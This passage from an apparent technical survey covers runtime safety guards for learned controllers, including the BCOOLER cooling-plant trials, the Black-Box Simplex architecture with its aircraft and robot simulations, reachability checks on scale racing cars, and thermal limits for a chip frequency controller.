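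*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a better-controlled test of a similar system, BCOOLER, at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. The rule-based controller had received extra tuning before the test, so the savings over a typical plant might be larger.

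*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning. It excludes Google's data centres because it found no public primary source establishing that the controller there used reinforcement learning. The data-centre system still chose its settings with trained networks, so it needed a guard for the same reasons.

BCOOLER had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. It could guarantee the action constraints by never proposing a forbidden setting. Meeting the sensor constraints depended on its predictions being right, so it used ten networks and added a margin where they disagreed. Luo and colleagues still allowed small violations, and the rule-based controller also violated some of the constraints.

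The building returned to its rule-based controller if BCOOLER exceeded a constraint by more than a set tolerance or couldn't find any permitted action. The researchers or the equipment supplier, Trane, could also switch BCOOLER off, and Trane then had to flip a switch by hand to turn it back on.

Sometimes BCOOLER found no permitted action because the constraints contradicted one another, even though nothing was wrong with the plant. In other cases, a hand-back revealed faulty sensor data. Recording the cause of each trip is therefore valuable, because it may be the guard or a sensor instead of the learned controller.

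BCOOLER also had a dwell time, which prevented a chiller, the machine that cools the water, from switching on and off more than once every two hours. The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues used a separate set of rules to decide how many chillers ran. A chip designer could similarly let the learned controller choose frequencies and use a fixed rule to limit how often the cores switch on and off.

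One of BCOOLER's successes also shows the risk of relying on a single sensor to enforce a limit. At one site, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F (about 1 °C) higher than the main sensor on the water supply. The limit was 45 °F at the main sensor, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as the model correcting for a badly calibrated sensor, which is right if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was reading low instead, the water was 2 °F too warm while the constraint appeared to hold.

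A chip controller rewarded for speed could learn the same habit and run up to the trip temperature of a watchdog whose sensor reads low. Training can steer a controller towards the conditions in which the sensor under-reads the most, which is another reason to allow for the worst sensor error.

The five-minute cycle suits a building's cooling plant, which changes slowly enough for cloud-based control and human intervention, but it is too slow for the illustrative chip. At 15 W, the chip would spend more than four of those five minutes above its limit, so its watchdog has to be local and automatic.

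### Black-Box Simplex

All these systems rely on a fallback that engineers trust in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking the fallback's plan each time it makes one. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
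2. The fallback adds further commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks the whole plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If the new plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan, which has already passed. A plan counts as safe only if the system would stay within its limits while repeating the plan's last command forever. A faulty fallback can't cause a violation, because its unsafe plans never replace a safe one. The proof assumes a correct decision module, an accurate model, and a safe initial plan. The advanced controller regains control as soon as a new plan passes, with no dwell time.

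In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. Both controllers used numerical optimisation, not learning. The decision module rejected ten plans, and every robot reached its target. The closest two came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the minimum of 1.7.

The second case study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. Here it was the *fallback* that used neural networks, which researchers had trained to imitate a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approaches were:

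| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex intervened less because it used nearly all the permitted space. With 15 simulated aircraft, it left a margin of half a foot. Real aircraft would need a larger separation to allow for wind and sensor error. Mehmood and colleagues show how to account for such errors with seven robots, and the extra calculation took about 2 milliseconds.

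Computing time is a bigger problem for the aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. A single processor simulating 15 aircraft one after another could cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, and the aircraft need nearly a minute to reach the centre of the circle. If the check didn't finish, the system would stay safe but keep following its stored plan. The first stored plan is to circle forever, so a slow computer could cause a lockout in the air. Faster code or parallel processors might prevent this.

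A chip seldom needs this method, because engineers can test a fixed low clock speed in advance. The method would be more useful if the fallback were complicated, such as a second learned controller that keeps essential work on schedule.

### When no single number marks danger

SmartOverclock's safeguards measure whether a higher speed is useful, not whether it is safe. Wang and colleagues also tested the broken model, stuck at top speed, on a busy database-like workload that benefits from overclocking. The results were still good, so nothing triggered the safeguards. But a processor running constant heavy work at its highest speed is also at its hottest. A learned frequency controller with safeguards like SOL's therefore still needs a separate temperature limit.

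When a system has guards for several quantities, Saxena and colleagues warn that preventing one violation can cause another and make the system swing between them. On a chip, a thermal guard might lower the clock speed, causing a missed deadline, and a deadline guard might then raise the clock speed again. The designer has to decide in advance which guard takes priority.

Even a long list of thresholds may not be enough for a moving vehicle, because the danger depends on how position, speed and direction combine. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested a guard on one-tenth-scale racing cars, in simulation and on hardware, with several kinds of controller, some of them learned. The guard runs a reachability check on the proposed command over a short period ahead. If the car could hit an obstacle, the edge of the track or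 another car, a safety controller takes over.

This works with any driving controller, since the guard examines only the effects of the controller's commands. But the calculation assumes that the other car will hold its speed and direction for that short period. If the other driver brakes or swerves, the car can leave the predicted area, and the guard may have approved a command that leads to a crash. The designer can allow for braking and swerving, but the predicted area then grows and the guard interrupts more harmless manoeuvres.

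A temperature cut-off avoids most of this difficulty because heat from any cause, including a second controller or warmer air, raises the same reading. It loses this advantage when the reading doesn't reflect the danger, as with a hot spot far from the sensor or damage from high voltage.
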